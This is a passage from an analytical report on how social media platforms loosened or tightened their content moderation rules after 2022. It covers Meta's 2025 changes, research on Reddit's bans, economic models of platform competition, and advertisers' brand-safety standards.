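| January and February 2023 | Meta | Restores Trump and says it will no longer stop users claiming that the 2020 election was stolen | Accounts and rules |
| March 2023 | YouTube | Lets Trump post again | Accounts |
| 2 June 2023 | YouTube | Stops removing false claims of fraud in past US presidential elections | Rules |
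| June 2023 | Meta | Restores the anti-vaccine campaigner Robert F. Kennedy Jr. on Instagram, and ends its Covid-19 misinformation rule in countries no longer under an emergency | Accounts and rules |
| August 2023 | Meta | Lets users opt out of part of its fact-checking system | Enforcement |
| December 2024 | YouTube | Allows up to half of a public-interest video to break its rules, instead of a quarter | Enforcement |
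| 7 January 2025 | Meta | Ends US fact-checking, narrows its hateful conduct rule and limits automated removal | Rules and enforcement |
| Early 2025 | YouTube | Drops "gender identity" from the groups listed in its hate speech policy, but says the policy itself has not changed | Rules |
| July 2025 | LinkedIn | Drops misgendering and deadnaming from its examples of hateful content | Rules |
| September 2025 | YouTube | Offers a way back to video makers it banned under old Covid-19 and election rules | Accounts |

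CJR's *The tech platforms have surrendered in the fight over election-related misinformation* (2023) describes the sequence of policy changes on election claims. Twitter argued in January 2022 that it had written its rule for use during an election, and Joe Biden had by then been president for a year. Meta justified Trump's return by saying the risk to public safety had "sufficiently receded". YouTube, which had removed tens of thousands of videos under its ban, said the ban risked curtailing political speech without meaningfully reducing violence. Love (2023), in *YouTube does an about-face on election denial videos*, noted that YouTube's reversal came as the next presidential campaign was heating up, and YouTube did not explain the timing.

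The Center for Countering Digital Hate condemned YouTube's decision. Anthony Romero, director of the American Civil Liberties Union, said that platforms should "err on the side of allowing a wide range of political speech". Some groups outside the companies had wanted this change, and a looser rule is not necessarily worse.

In December 2023, Free Press, an American campaign group unrelated to the news site of that name, counted 17 policies against hate and disinformation that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had dropped in a year (Free Press, 2023). It called Twitter the worst offender. The three companies had also laid off more than 40,000 employees and contractors between them.

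The 40,000 total covers jobs of every kind, and Free Press says many were in trust and safety but doesn't specify how many. The count of 17 weights a narrow exception the same as a broad ban. Free Press also picked three companies that it believed were backsliding, so the count can't show how common the trend was across the industry. A follow-up before the 2024 election found that, with few exceptions, the problem had grown worse.

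### Meta's changes in January 2025

Meta made its largest single change on 7 January 2025. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) reports that the company had hired 40,000 moderators worldwide and become the leading funder of outside fact-checkers after criticism over the 2016 election. Zuckerberg announced that day that Meta would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States and replace them with a version of X's Community Notes. Meta would also recommend more political posts and move some moderation staff from California to Texas.

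Meta narrowed its hateful conduct rule. The new text allows users to allege "mental illness or abnormality" on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, argue that gay people should not serve in the military, and describe women as property. Meta also deleted a sentence stating that hateful speech can promote violence offline.

Meta's change to enforcement probably mattered more than its change to fact-checking. Automated filters had previously searched for violations of every rule. Zuckerberg said they would now look only for illegal and "high-severity" material, such as terrorism and drugs, and that Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. The ten current and former employees who spoke to Platformer expected much more harmful speech as a result. Most worried more about the limits on enforcement and the loosened hate speech rules than about fact-checking.

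Zuckerberg's reason was that the filters made too many mistakes, and they did make many. A filter once removed one of Newton's posts after misclassifying it as support for Al Qaeda, and people on the left have complained about Meta removing posts that supported Palestinians. Newton still opposed the changes and thought the company should have improved the filters instead of switching them off.

Alexios Mantzarlis, who helped set up Meta's fact-checking partnerships, disputed Zuckerberg's claim that the fact-checkers were biased. He said conservatives received more corrections because they shared more false stories, and that much of what fact-checkers flagged was spam with no political content. Community Notes, which replaced the fact-checkers, also depends on them to some extent, since many notes cite work by the groups that Meta stopped funding.

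### What happened on Facebook afterwards

The most detailed outside measurement comes from *Safety Off*, a report published on 9 June 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group whose head warned of a race to the bottom. It compares Facebook comments in the six months before Meta's announcement with those in the six months after, using nearly 8 million comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that two OpenAI language models sorted the comments, and that manual checks found the sorting about 79 percent accurate.

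Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that the number of abusive comments tripled and the number of violent threats quadrupled. The total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the last two columns of the table give the number of abusive comments per 10,000 comments.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after |
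|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Relative to the number of comments, threats rose by about two thirds and hateful comments by about 70 percent, while bullying did not rise. The fourfold increases in the headlines thus come partly from a larger share of threatening or hateful comments and partly from more comments overall.

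The number of threats is the better measure of politicians' safety, since a member of Congress who receives four times as many death threats is no safer if supporters also comment more. The rate is the better guide to whether filters were catching less, because Meta's decision to recommend more political posts probably helped to increase the traffic. Even the rate could have risen for other reasons, because the earlier six months covered an election campaign and the later six the start of a new presidency. The study has no comparison group, such as politicians in a country where Meta's rules stayed the same.

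The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found a similar jump. Antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of Jewish members of Congress rose from an average of 6.5 to 29.9 a day after 4 February 2025, according to *The Data Makes it Undeniable*, an opinion article in the Jewish Exponent. This is also a count from much the same kind of page, so it has the same weakness.

Meta said that it could not comment fully without a detailed review, but that its own data showed the prevalence of hate speech holding steady throughout 2025. Prevalence is Meta's estimate of the share of all views that go to posts breaking a rule. Meta's figure covers all of Facebook, while the campaigners looked at replies to politicians, so both findings could be true. Meta also stopped counting some posts as hateful in January 2025, so a steady figure could conceal an increase under the old rule.

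Meta automatically removed 35 million pieces of harmful content in the six months before its policy change and 17.2 million in the six months after. User reports, which were supposed to make up for the drop, rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. In this case the drop in removals does indicate looser enforcement, because Meta had announced that it would remove less. The company had also promised fewer errors, and in its May 2025 quarterly report it said that mistaken enforcement in the United States had fallen by about half.

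Meta said in the same report that the changes had little effect on the prevalence of harmful material. But campaigners who had surveyed users said the company's figures did not reflect people's experience of targeted hate, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Ynetnews reports that many of the comments quoted in *Safety Off* disappeared shortly before its publication. If Meta took them down, they presumably still broke its rules and Meta had not found them. In a similar case that the Oversight Board decided in June 2026, Meta left up an AI-generated image of a Jewish man laughing with the devil after someone reported it. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) says the company found that the post broke its hateful conduct rule only after the board raised it.

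The Center for Countering Digital Hate has an interest in these results, since its stated goal is to increase "the economic and reputational costs" for platforms that spread hate. That is a reason to check its methods closely, though the counts of removed content come from Meta.

### Companies that held still or became stricter

Several large platforms kept their main rules after X loosened its own, and some added to them. Unchanged rules rarely make the news, so any list of changes will exaggerate how many companies followed X.

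TikTok published new guidelines in March 2023, five months after Musk bought Twitter. They banned climate misinformation that contradicts well-established science and set rules for AI-generated video. TikTok later cut hundreds of jobs, many of them held by moderators in Malaysia, as it shifted towards automated review. It therefore cut moderation staff as X had, but made its written rules stricter.

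Reddit laid off about 5 percent of its staff in June 2023, mainly to try to break even, but kept the ban on hate that it had adopted in 2020. In March 2025 it became stricter and began to warn users who repeatedly upvoted violent posts that it later removed. Its earlier rules had mostly punished the people who wrote such posts.

Pinterest banned false claims about climate change in April 2022, six months before Twitter changed hands. It already had fairly broad rules against misinformation, and it announced no retreat like Meta's in the next three years. People use Pinterest mainly to collect pictures of things like recipes and furniture, so it loses less political discussion by keeping such rules.

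Bluesky, a small network that grew quickly as people left X, said in November 2024 that it would increase its contract moderators from 25 to 100. Much of the increase was to keep up with growth. But a company trying to attract people who disliked X also had a reason to be stricter than X, just as YouTube gained from removing the Pelosi video when Facebook would not.

In July 2025, LinkedIn deleted misgendering and deadnaming from its examples of hateful content, but said that targeting someone in this way would still break its harassment rules. If so, the looser wording may not change the outcome for users.

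Even Meta became stricter in some areas. In July 2024, six months before its broad retreat, it widened its hate speech rule to remove more posts that use "Zionist" to attack Jews or Israelis. Before the 2024 election, Meta, Google, Snap, TikTok and YouTube all pledged to moderate posts in several languages other than English, according to Free Press. All except TikTok also told Free Press they planned to flag AI-generated material meant to mislead people.

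### Rules that nobody loosened

Every large platform kept its ban on child sexual abuse material and its rules against terrorism. Meta also made terrorism one of the subjects its filters would still search for after January 2025.

The companies also kept some of their rules against election misinformation. The First Amendment Coalition notes that when YouTube allowed claims that the 2020 election had been stolen, it continued to remove lies about when, where and how to vote. Twitter made the same distinction in January 2022. Fung's *How Republicans pushed social media companies to stop fighting election misinformation* found in October 2024 that the platforms still banned posts that suppressed voting or encouraged violence near polling places.

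A false polling date can stop someone from voting, while a claim about a past election does no such immediate harm. Both major American parties also have reason to want correct polling information, and some states punish people who give voters false instructions. Most of the rules that survived similarly addressed a clear harm and had either a law or broad agreement behind them. They resemble the rules platforms had agreed on while they were tightening their policies. The rules they dropped were mainly on contested subjects, such as Covid-19 and gender identity, where the companies had never agreed as fully.

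### The argument that Musk gave other companies cover

Newton made the best-known case that Twitter's changes made it easier for others to follow. In Platformer's *The platforms give up on 2020 lies*, written after YouTube's reversal in June 2023, he argues that one of Musk's functions is to "give cover to other companies seeking to make unpalatable decisions". Newton says that Musk acted first and loudest, and that milder moves by other companies drew "barely a whimper". His examples extend beyond content rules to mass layoffs, paid account verification and an end to remote work.

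Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that monitors large tech companies, told Recruiting News Network that Twitter "provided cover" for its rivals by making layoffs first. David Karpf, a media scholar at George Washington University, told Fung that Musk had made it socially and politically easier to abandon earlier commitments.

The argument depends on criticism costing later firms less than the first. Suppose a company would save $50 million a year by cutting a safety team. If it acted alone, it would expect bad publicity to cost it $80 million, so it keeps the team. Then a rival makes a much deeper cut. Journalists and campaigners concentrate on the rival, and the company now expects its own smaller cut to cost only $30 million in lost goodwill. It therefore makes the cut, although neither the savings nor its opinion of the team has changed.

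On this account, the cover a first mover provides affects only companies that already want to loosen a rule, so Pinterest's decision to keep its rules does not refute the argument. This also makes the argument hard to test, because almost any pattern of followers and holdouts would fit it. Researchers can still check whether later companies acted after the first mover had drawn criticism and whether they drew less criticism themselves, as the argument implies.

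### How well the dates fit

The layoffs fit a cascade less well than Newton and Paul suggest. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts on 9 November 2022, five days after Twitter's mass layoffs, which is too soon for Meta to have planned cuts on that scale in response. An article in Tech Policy Press points to the collapse of technology shares after the pandemic as a cause, though it too says that Musk started the trend. Twitter's layoffs could still have given other companies cover for the rounds of layoffs in 2023 or for their choice of teams to cut.

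Trump's return to Facebook is weaker evidence that rivals followed Twitter than it seems. Karpf argues that Twitter gave other platforms more justification to restore Trump by doing so first. But Facebook had said in June 2021 that it would reconsider his suspension in January 2023, two years after it began. Meta would therefore have faced the decision that month whoever owned Twitter, though Musk's example may have affected what it decided.

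Meta had also begun to rethink its Covid-19 rule before Musk took over Twitter. In July 2022 it asked the Oversight Board whether it should keep removing false claims about the disease. The board answered in April 2023, and Meta narrowed the rule that June. By then the United States had ended its public health emergency, which gave every platform a reason to reconsider.

Twitter loosened its rules on false claims about the 2020 election before Meta and YouTube did, which is the order Newton describes. He acknowledges that Twitter's previous managers made that change. They made it quietly, and the public learned of it ten months later, so Twitter drew little criticism that could have shielded the other companies. Meta took almost two years to follow, and YouTube more than two. Musk's refusal to enforce any rule on the subject may have made Meta's and YouTube's decisions look moderate by comparison,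 but that would have protected them less than if Twitter had drawn the criticism first.

Meta's changes in January 2025 show the clearest influence from X, because Meta copied Community Notes, but they don't fit well with the claim that companies face less criticism when they follow a rival. Meta's own staff, fact-checkers and campaigners attacked the changes immediately, and a former employee told Platformer that they could be "a precursor for genocide". X had lost much of its advertising by then, so Meta may still have suffered less than X, but nobody appears to have measured the criticism each company received.

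Twitter's change alone also doesn't explain the timing of Meta's. Twitter deleted its protections for transgender people in April 2023, and any cover this gave Meta was available for 21 months before Meta acted. Something else must have changed by January 2025, and the obvious candidate is Trump's election two months earlier. YouTube and LinkedIn edited their own wording on gender identity within seven months of Meta's announcement. If cover helped them, Meta probably supplied more of it than X, because Meta was larger and more respectable and its change was more recent.

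Newton, Paul and Karpf infer mostly from the order of events that Twitter gave its rivals cover to loosen their policies. They have no evidence as direct as Zuckerberg's account of how he decided to remove Jones. YouTube's stated reasons in 2023 did not mention Twitter, though a company relying on a rival for cover would hardly have said so. Other observers listed several causes. The Washington Post, in a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Bummer?* (2023), blamed layoffs, a lawsuit over government pressure on platforms, and Musk having "reset industry standards". Conservative commentators welcomed YouTube's reversal as a response to competition from Twitter, according to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors them. On that view, YouTube moved because it feared losing its audience, and Musk's willingness to take the blame mattered little.

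## Competition for users

The simplest argument for a race to the bottom in content policy is that people who dislike strict rules leave for a looser rival, and the stricter platform relaxes its rules to keep users. In mathematical models by economists and computer scientists, whether this happens depends on what users like, how easily they can move and how advertisers react. The best evidence on what people do when a platform becomes stricter comes from Reddit, which closed hateful forums in 2015 and 2020.

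### One platform without rivals

Most social media platforms charge advertisers but not users. Madio and Quinn model such a platform in *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms* (2024; journal version 2025). They call a post unsafe if it is lawful but advertisers would rather not appear beside it. Given six parameters, the platform chooses a price for advertising and the share *m* of unsafe posts to remove.

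| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Harm to an advertiser's reputation if the platform removes nothing | 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 |
| φ | What a user gains from unsafe posts (negative if users dislike them) | 0 |
| γ | How much each advertisement annoys a user | 0.5 |
| r | What each user is worth to an advertiser | 0.9 |
| u | What a user gains from safe posts | 0.9 |
| c | Cost of moderation | 0.5 |

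In Madio and Quinn's model, users join a platform if its posts are worth more to them than the annoyance of the advertisements and whatever else they could be doing. Advertisers join if reaching users is worth more than the price, the harm to their reputation and the alternative, such as cable television. Moderating at level m costs the platform cm²/2, so each further step costs more than the last because, they argue, the remaining posts are harder to judge.

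The most profitable share to remove is

m* = L(ru − L) / (2c(1 + γr) − L²), where L = λ − rφ.

L is the harm unsafe posts do to advertisers, minus the value to advertisers of the extra users those posts attract. The platform removes none of these posts if L is zero or less, and all of them if L is large and moderation is cheap.

When λ = 0.4 and the other parameters have the values in the table, L is 0.4 and ru is 0.81. The numerator is then 0.4 × 0.41 = 0.164 and the denominator is 1.45 − 0.16 = 1.29, so the platform removes about 12.7 percent of unsafe posts. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of λ and for cheaper moderation.

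| Harm to advertisers (λ) | Share removed when c = 0.5 | Advertising price when c = 0.5 | Share removed when c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.7% | 0.31 | 22.6% |
| 0.4 | 12.7% | 0.23 | 39.0% |
| 0.6 | 11.6% | 0.14 | 57.3% |

When moderation is cheap, the platform removes more as advertisers become more sensitive to unsafe posts. When moderation is expensive, the share removed rises and then falls, because very sensitive advertisers pay so little that the platform has less revenue to protect by moderating.

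A platform also removes less when its users enjoy unsafe posts. If λ stays at 0.4 and users enjoy such posts a little (φ = 0.2), L drops to 0.22 and the platform removes 9.3 percent instead of 12.7. Some users do enjoy posts that advertisers avoid, since Tumblr lost nearly 30 percent of its traffic after it banned pornography. The values in these examples are illustrative, so the direction of each change matters more than its size.

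### Adding a rival

Madio and Quinn then add a second, identical platform. Each user joins exactly one, while advertisers can use both. A new number, τ, measures how strongly users prefer one platform for reasons unrelated to its rules or advertisements. When τ is small, users switch easily, so competition for them is intense.

In this setting, a rival's looser rules could lead a platform to loosen its own. The rival has more unsafe posts, which put advertisers off, so it shows fewer advertisements. Users who enjoy the posts or dislike advertisements move to it. The first platform then has fewer users to offer advertisers, so they pay less. Because each advertiser that moderation would attract is now worth less to the platform, it moderates less to save money.

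The next table puts numbers into their formula for two platforms, with λ = 0.2 and r, γ and c as before.

| Users' taste for unsafe posts (φ) | Share removed, weak competition (τ = 1) | Share removed, fierce competition (τ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoy them (0.1) | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Indifferent (0) | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Dislike them (−0.1) | 5.7% | 6.3% |

Fiercer competition loosens the rules unless users dislike unsafe posts enough. In the model, this means that −φ exceeds λγ/2, which is 0.05 in this example. Mild dislike is not enough because stricter rules attract advertisers, and the extra ads drive users away. The model can therefore produce looser rules even if nobody wants to read hateful posts.

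Field experiments give mixed evidence on users' tastes. Madio and Quinn cite one on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in which toxic posts increased engagement, and two on Twitter in which moderating hate speech had no significant effect on how much users valued the service. Engagement is an imperfect measure of taste, because people also reply to posts that make them angry. But if users are close to indifferent on average, the model predicts that competition will loosen rules slightly.

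Madio and Quinn's model has two limits as an account of a cascade. First, the platforms choose their rules at the same moment, so neither follows the other. Madio and Quinn show that both become looser when switching is easier, which is slightly different from one platform loosening because the other did. Second, the model leaves out the benefit users get from one another's presence. Someone whose friends are all on Facebook may stay there whatever its rules are.

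### When strict rules attract users

*Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) models users who judge a platform by one another's posts. Posts lie along a line, for example from left to right in politics. Each user posts from one point on the line and likes posts within some range. Users join a platform, or stay, only if a large enough share of its posts falls within their range. The platform sets a "moderation window" and bans anyone who posts outside it.

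In this model, a few trolls can drive everyone else off a site. Suppose 99 people like one another's posts, and a hundredth will read anything but posts things the others dislike. Each of the 99 joins only if they like at least half of what they see. If the troll arrives first, each later visitor sees only the troll's posts and leaves. If the platform bans the troll, all 99 join.

The result depends on the order of arrival. If five of the 99 join before the troll, the sixth finds most posts agreeable and the site fills up as usual. The danger is therefore greatest for new and small sites. Dwork and colleagues also construct larger communities that one unwelcome arrival can break up, but only where many members were already close to leaving.

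A new platform could win users from an established one by being stricter, but in the paper's example it wins them by being more permissive. A large platform bans its most extreme group, say 5 percent of all users, and at first keeps the rest. A rival with no rules opens, and the banned group joins it. The group closest to them in opinion likes everything on the new site but still sees some posts it dislikes on the old one, so it moves too. Its arrival makes the new site attractive to the next group, and so on until the old platform has only 10 percent of users. The old platform would have done better to allow the extreme group from the start and lose the 10 percent who could not tolerate them.

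In another of their examples, most users sit together in the middle of the line. The established platform can ban the fringe on one or both sides without anyone in the middle leaving with them. The two examples differ in whether ordinary users like what the banned group posts. If they do, strict rules are risky for the platform; otherwise it can largely set the rules it prefers.

### Sasaki and Langbort's conditions for staying strict

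In *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms*, Sasaki and Langbort (2024) ask how strict a popular platform can be when its rival has no rules. Their model has one news source, such as a well-known commentator, who sometimes reports events that did not happen. In their standard example, a surprising event happens one time in five. Followers still do best to believe the source as long as it invents the event in no more than 58 percent of the cases where nothing happened.

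The popular platform limits how often the source may lie. The source can accept the limit, or it can move to the rival and lie more often to fewer people. Followers who go with the source get its news but lose contact with friends who stay behind. The popular platform can keep a strict limit without losing anyone if enough of the following hold:

- It is better than the rival for keeping in touch with friends, through its features or because people have more friends there.
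- Its users belong to close-knit groups, so most of a person's friends would stay if the source left.
- News spreads easily from person to person. The source then reaches much of its audience through distant followers, who have little reason to move.
- The people closest to the source are not especially sympathetic to it. This matters less when news spreads easily.

In an idealised network of unlimited size, where each person who hears the news tells more than one other person on average, the platform can ban lying entirely and keep all its users, even if the rival has somewhat better features.

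Sasaki and Langbort leave out advertisers, who they think would only make strict rules easier to keep. They also assume that people use one platform at a time. If people use both platforms, the source can leave the popular one without taking anyone with it, and that platform can then be as strict as it likes. But someone with little time online may in practice drop one of the two.

Their model explains better than Madio and Quinn's why a large platform might ignore a rival with looser rules. It also suggests that strict rules are riskiest for a platform when a popular person can leave or a whole group of friends can leave together. Reddit, with its thousands of separate communities, is a good place to look for such departures.

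### Reddit's rules from 2015 to 2020

Reddit's users post in forums called subreddits, which cover subjects from swimming to national politics. Volunteer moderators set each forum's rules, and the company long preferred to leave decisions to them. Until 2015, Reddit allowed forums dedicated to hating particular groups.

In May 2015 Reddit began introducing a policy against harassment, according to *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021). It would close forums whose members used them to harass individuals if the moderators did not intervene. On 10 June it closed five forums. The largest was r/fatpeoplehate, which had more than 150,000 subscribers and where users posted pictures of overweight people to ridicule them. In August Reddit closed a racist forum with over 20,000 subscribers.

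In a post that year, quoted in *Hate speech, Censorship, and Freedom of Speech* (2022), Reddit argued that "unfettered free speech can make Reddit a less enjoyable place to visit" and that it could also harm people outside Reddit. The first reason is close to Dwork and colleagues' argument for banning trolls.

Reddit then widened its rules in stages. In 2017 it introduced a rule on violent content. That October it quarantined r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed their looks for their lack of relationships, and closed it two weeks later. A quarantined forum disappears from Reddit's search results and front page, and visitors see a warning before they can enter. In 2018 Reddit said it would quarantine forums devoted to Holocaust denial and other hoaxes.

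The largest dispute concerned r/The_Donald, which supporters of Donald Trump created in June 2015. Reddit quarantined it in June 2019 over violent comments. In February 2020 it removed several of the forum's moderators and stopped most members from posting.

On 29 June 2020 Reddit banned all hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums, including r/The_Donald, which had been inactive for months. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) describes most of them as far right or far left. The largest was r/chapotraphouse, a left-wing forum. The change came during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, when moderators of some of Reddit's biggest forums demanded action. Reddit depends on these unpaid moderators to run the site, so some of its most valuable users were pushing for stricter rules.

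### What members did after the 2015 bans

In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed members of r/fatpeoplehate and the racist forum through 2015. They compared each member with a user who had posted in related forums that Reddit left open, matching the pairs on account age, the approval their comments had received and the number of posts before the ban.

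| After the ban | Members of the closed forum | Similar users |
|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate: stopped posting | 21.2% | 10.5% |
| r/fatpeoplehate: deleted account | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Racist forum: stopped posting | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Racist forum: deleted account | 21.3% | 13.4% |

Reddit lost some users because of the ban. About 2,400 more r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting than expected from the comparison group, a small loss for a site of Reddit's size. Most members of both forums stayed, and they posted about as much as similar users.

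They also used far fewer hateful words. Chandrasekharan and colleagues listed words typical of each forum, then kept those that people mostly used to express hatred. Use of these words, relative to the comparison group, fell by 91 percent among r/fatpeoplehate members and by 81 percent among members of the racist forum. Use of words on the full lists, which included words that are often harmless, fell by 82 and 59 percent.

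Members of the banned forums set up replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed these or they died out within weeks. Many members became more active in other existing forums, though the study found no significant rise in hateful language there.

Part of the fall in hateful words is automatic because, as Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out, earlier studies included posts from the closed forums in the "before" figures. A person who posted slurs only in r/fatpeoplehate would appear to have reformed even if their behaviour elsewhere had not changed.

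### The 2020 bans and people who stayed

Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this problem by counting only comments outside the closed forums. They used nearly all public Reddit comments from 2020, about 2.1 billion, and identified 189,000 people who had commented between January and March in a forum that Reddit later closed. Reddit left these people's accounts open, so the researchers could see what they did next.

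These members were no more likely to leave Reddit than other users. Those who had been most active in the closed forums commented about 5 or 10 percent more elsewhere, depending on the estimate. They tried new forums in the weeks after the ban and spent more time in ones they already used. The increase came from left-wing members, who commented about 15 percent more, while right-wing members commented no more than before. The researchers suggest that left-wing members may have found substitutes more easily.

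Members of the closed forums also used about 20 percent fewer slurs elsewhere on Reddit, mainly because right-wing members posted fewer homophobic, transphobic and antisemitic comments. This drop is much smaller than those measured in 2015, but it is better evidence that people changed their behavior. The researchers counted slurs from a fixed list, so they would miss hatred expressed in other words.

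Reddit's users neither left nor became less active, which is the most important result for a platform worried about competition. Di Lizia and Shevchenko conclude that rules against hate speech can be compatible with a platform's commercial interests. This fits the example in which ordinary users do not follow banned users off the platform. Reddit may be unusual, though, because someone who loses one forum there can still use thousands of others, while someone banned from Twitter loses access to the whole site.

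### Communities that moved to their own sites

Members of two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, did leave together. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied these moves in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* The leaders of both communities set up independent websites and encouraged members to join them. The moderators of r/The_Donald had created theirs, thedonald.win, in 2019, after Reddit quarantined the community. The study covers the 120 days before and after Reddit stopped members from posting. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's totals.

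| Community | Period | People who posted | Posts and comments | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | On Reddit | 80,002 | 2.95 million | 37 |
| thedonald.win | After the move | 38,510 | 2.67 million | 69 |
| r/Incels | On Reddit | 18,088 | 358,000 | 20 |
| incels.co | After the move | 2,270 | 411,000 | 181 |

The number of people who posted fell by about half for r/The_Donald and by almost nine tenths for r/Incels, and both communities attracted fewer newcomers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also report a significant drop in posting at both sites, although the raw number of posts in the Incels community was 15 percent higher after the move.

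The people who moved posted more than the average member had on Reddit, mostly because the most dedicated members were the ones who moved. The researchers traced 8,651 people who used the same name on Reddit and thedonald.win, and 286 who did so across the Incels sites, and found that they posted less after moving.

On thedonald.win, members became more hostile when discussing opponents such as Democrats, and they used "we" and "they" more often. The Incels community showed few significant changes. A ban can therefore make a community smaller and, in some cases, more extreme. Reddit bears little of the harm from increased extremism, so the result is better evidence of harm to society than of Reddit's incentives.

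Di Lizia and Shevchenko's finding that almost nobody left Reddit because of the 2020 ban may seem to conflict with this, since their sample includes members of r/The_Donald. Many of them may have used both sites, posting about Trump on thedonald.win and still using Reddit for sport or games. If so, Reddit would have lost some of their time but kept them as users, which is the case in which Sasaki and Langbort expect strict rules to be safest.

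These sites also did not attract people with milder views, as the rival does in Dwork and colleagues' example. The community on thedonald.win was half the size of the one that Reddit had shut down. After the 2015 bans, some users moved to Voat, an imitation of Reddit with looser rules. A study that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite found that such alternatives struggled to match the variety of Reddit's forums. Users who wanted to post insults but also to read about other subjects, such as cooking, had good reason to stay on Reddit.

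### People who left X

Reddit is an example of a platform tightening its rules. Twitter loosened its rules after Musk bought it, and users who preferred stricter rules could move to several rivals that had kept them.

Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that each set their own rules, grew first. Its founder, Eugen Rochko, reported that monthly users rose from about 300,000 in October 2022 to 2.5 million in November. By the end of January 2023 the number had fallen to about 1.4 million, as one would expect if many new users' friends had remained on Twitter.

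Meta opened Threads in July 2023, and 100 million people signed up within five days. They could use their Instagram accounts and find people they already followed there, which removed much of the difficulty of switching that protects established platforms. Meta reported 300 million monthly users in December 2024 and more than 400 million in August 2025. Musk said in May 2024 that X had about 600 million monthly users.

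Bluesky, which began as a project inside Twitter, passed 20 million accounts in November 2024, shortly after the US presidential election, and 40 million by the end of 2025. These totals count all registered accounts, including inactive ones, so Bluesky is much further behind Threads than they suggest.

None of these figures measures how many people left X. Many people who joined another network kept their X accounts, and people also left over Musk's politics, technical changes and the price of new features. The growth of Threads is particularly weak evidence that users prefer stricter rules, because Threads has the same content rules as Facebook and Instagram and kept growing after Meta loosened them in January 2025.

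## Advertisers

Most large social media platforms get most of their income from advertisers, who can leave more easily than users because they don't risk losing touch with friends. Brand safety is the industry's term for advertisers' efforts to keep their ads away from content that could harm their image. It became a bigger concern with programmatic advertising, in which software buys ad space aimed at a type of viewer, so a company may not know which video its ad ran beside. Because the same large companies advertise on several platforms, their demands can be a shared cause of rules becoming more alike at rival platforms.

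### Four ways advertisers shape what people see

In *From brand safety to suitability*, Griffin (2023) used policy statements from Meta, YouTube and TikTok to identify four ways advertisers influence platforms: general bans, loss of ad income, settings that advertisers choose, and recommendations.

General bans remove a post for everyone. When Griffin wrote, every major Western platform except Twitter strictly banned sexual content, and researchers attribute this largely to advertisers who want their ads to appear near "family-friendly" content. Meta told advertisers that Facebook's rules matched or exceeded the industry's minimum standard on every point. Platforms often enforce their rules less strictly on profitable material, such as celebrities' posts and sexualised images in ads.

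Platforms can also stop running ads beside a post without removing it, which the industry calls demonetisation. YouTube's guidance to advertisers treated videos about "sensitive current events like war, death, or tragedy" as unsafe, so a journalist could cover a war on YouTube and earn no ad revenue from the video. Meta's vaguer guidance listed only what "may" lose ads, including any "discussion" of nudity, which gave people a reason to avoid more subjects than necessary.

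Advertisers can narrow their choice further through settings. YouTube, Meta and TikTok each sort the posts that may carry ads into three tiers, from the most cautious ("limited") to the least. The middle tier is usually the default. Griffin argues that if most advertisers never change the setting, a post outside the middle tier may lose nearly as much income as one that can carry no ads.

There is less evidence on recommendations. Platforms have an obvious reason to promote posts that carry ads, but YouTube has denied that demonetisation affects what it recommends. Jörg Sprave, who founded a union for YouTube video makers, found the two closely linked, but he tested only his own channel. TikTok said openly in 2022 that it would recommend aspiring influencers' posts more if they took part in campaigns for brands.

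Of the four, only general bans change what users may post. A platform can use the other three to satisfy advertisers without making its content policy stricter, and it can loosen its bans while assuring advertisers that their ads won't appear near the newly allowed posts.

### GARM and the common standard

The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body based in Belgium, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026) lists Adidas, Mars, Mastercard, Procter & Gamble and Unilever among its founding members. GARM wrote a "brand safety floor" describing content that no ad should appear beside. For material above the floor, it wrote a "suitability" framework that sorted treatments of 11 topics into high, medium and low risk. Roughly, an educational treatment of a topic was low risk and a glamorising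 one was high risk.

Suitability was meant to let each brand choose for itself, but Griffin found that it mostly made platforms more alike, for three reasons. Meta and TikTok modelled their tiers on YouTube's. The platforms also worked from the same standard, and soon after the 2020 Facebook boycott the major ones agreed to align their definitions of hate speech with the WFA's. Finally, Meta and TikTok both hired Zefr, a software company whose system for classifying posts was based on GARM's framework. Zefr also built a set of labelled examples that it hoped the whole industry would use to train filters.

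Suppose someone posts the same video about drug policy on TikTok and Instagram. Zefr's software rates it medium to high risk on both, so both platforms put it outside the middle tier. Most advertisers have kept the default setting, so the video earns little on either platform, although neither has a rule against it and neither looked at what the other did. This is harmonisation in Holzinger and Knill's sense, much like the shared database of terrorist files, except that the companies share categories instead of a list of files.

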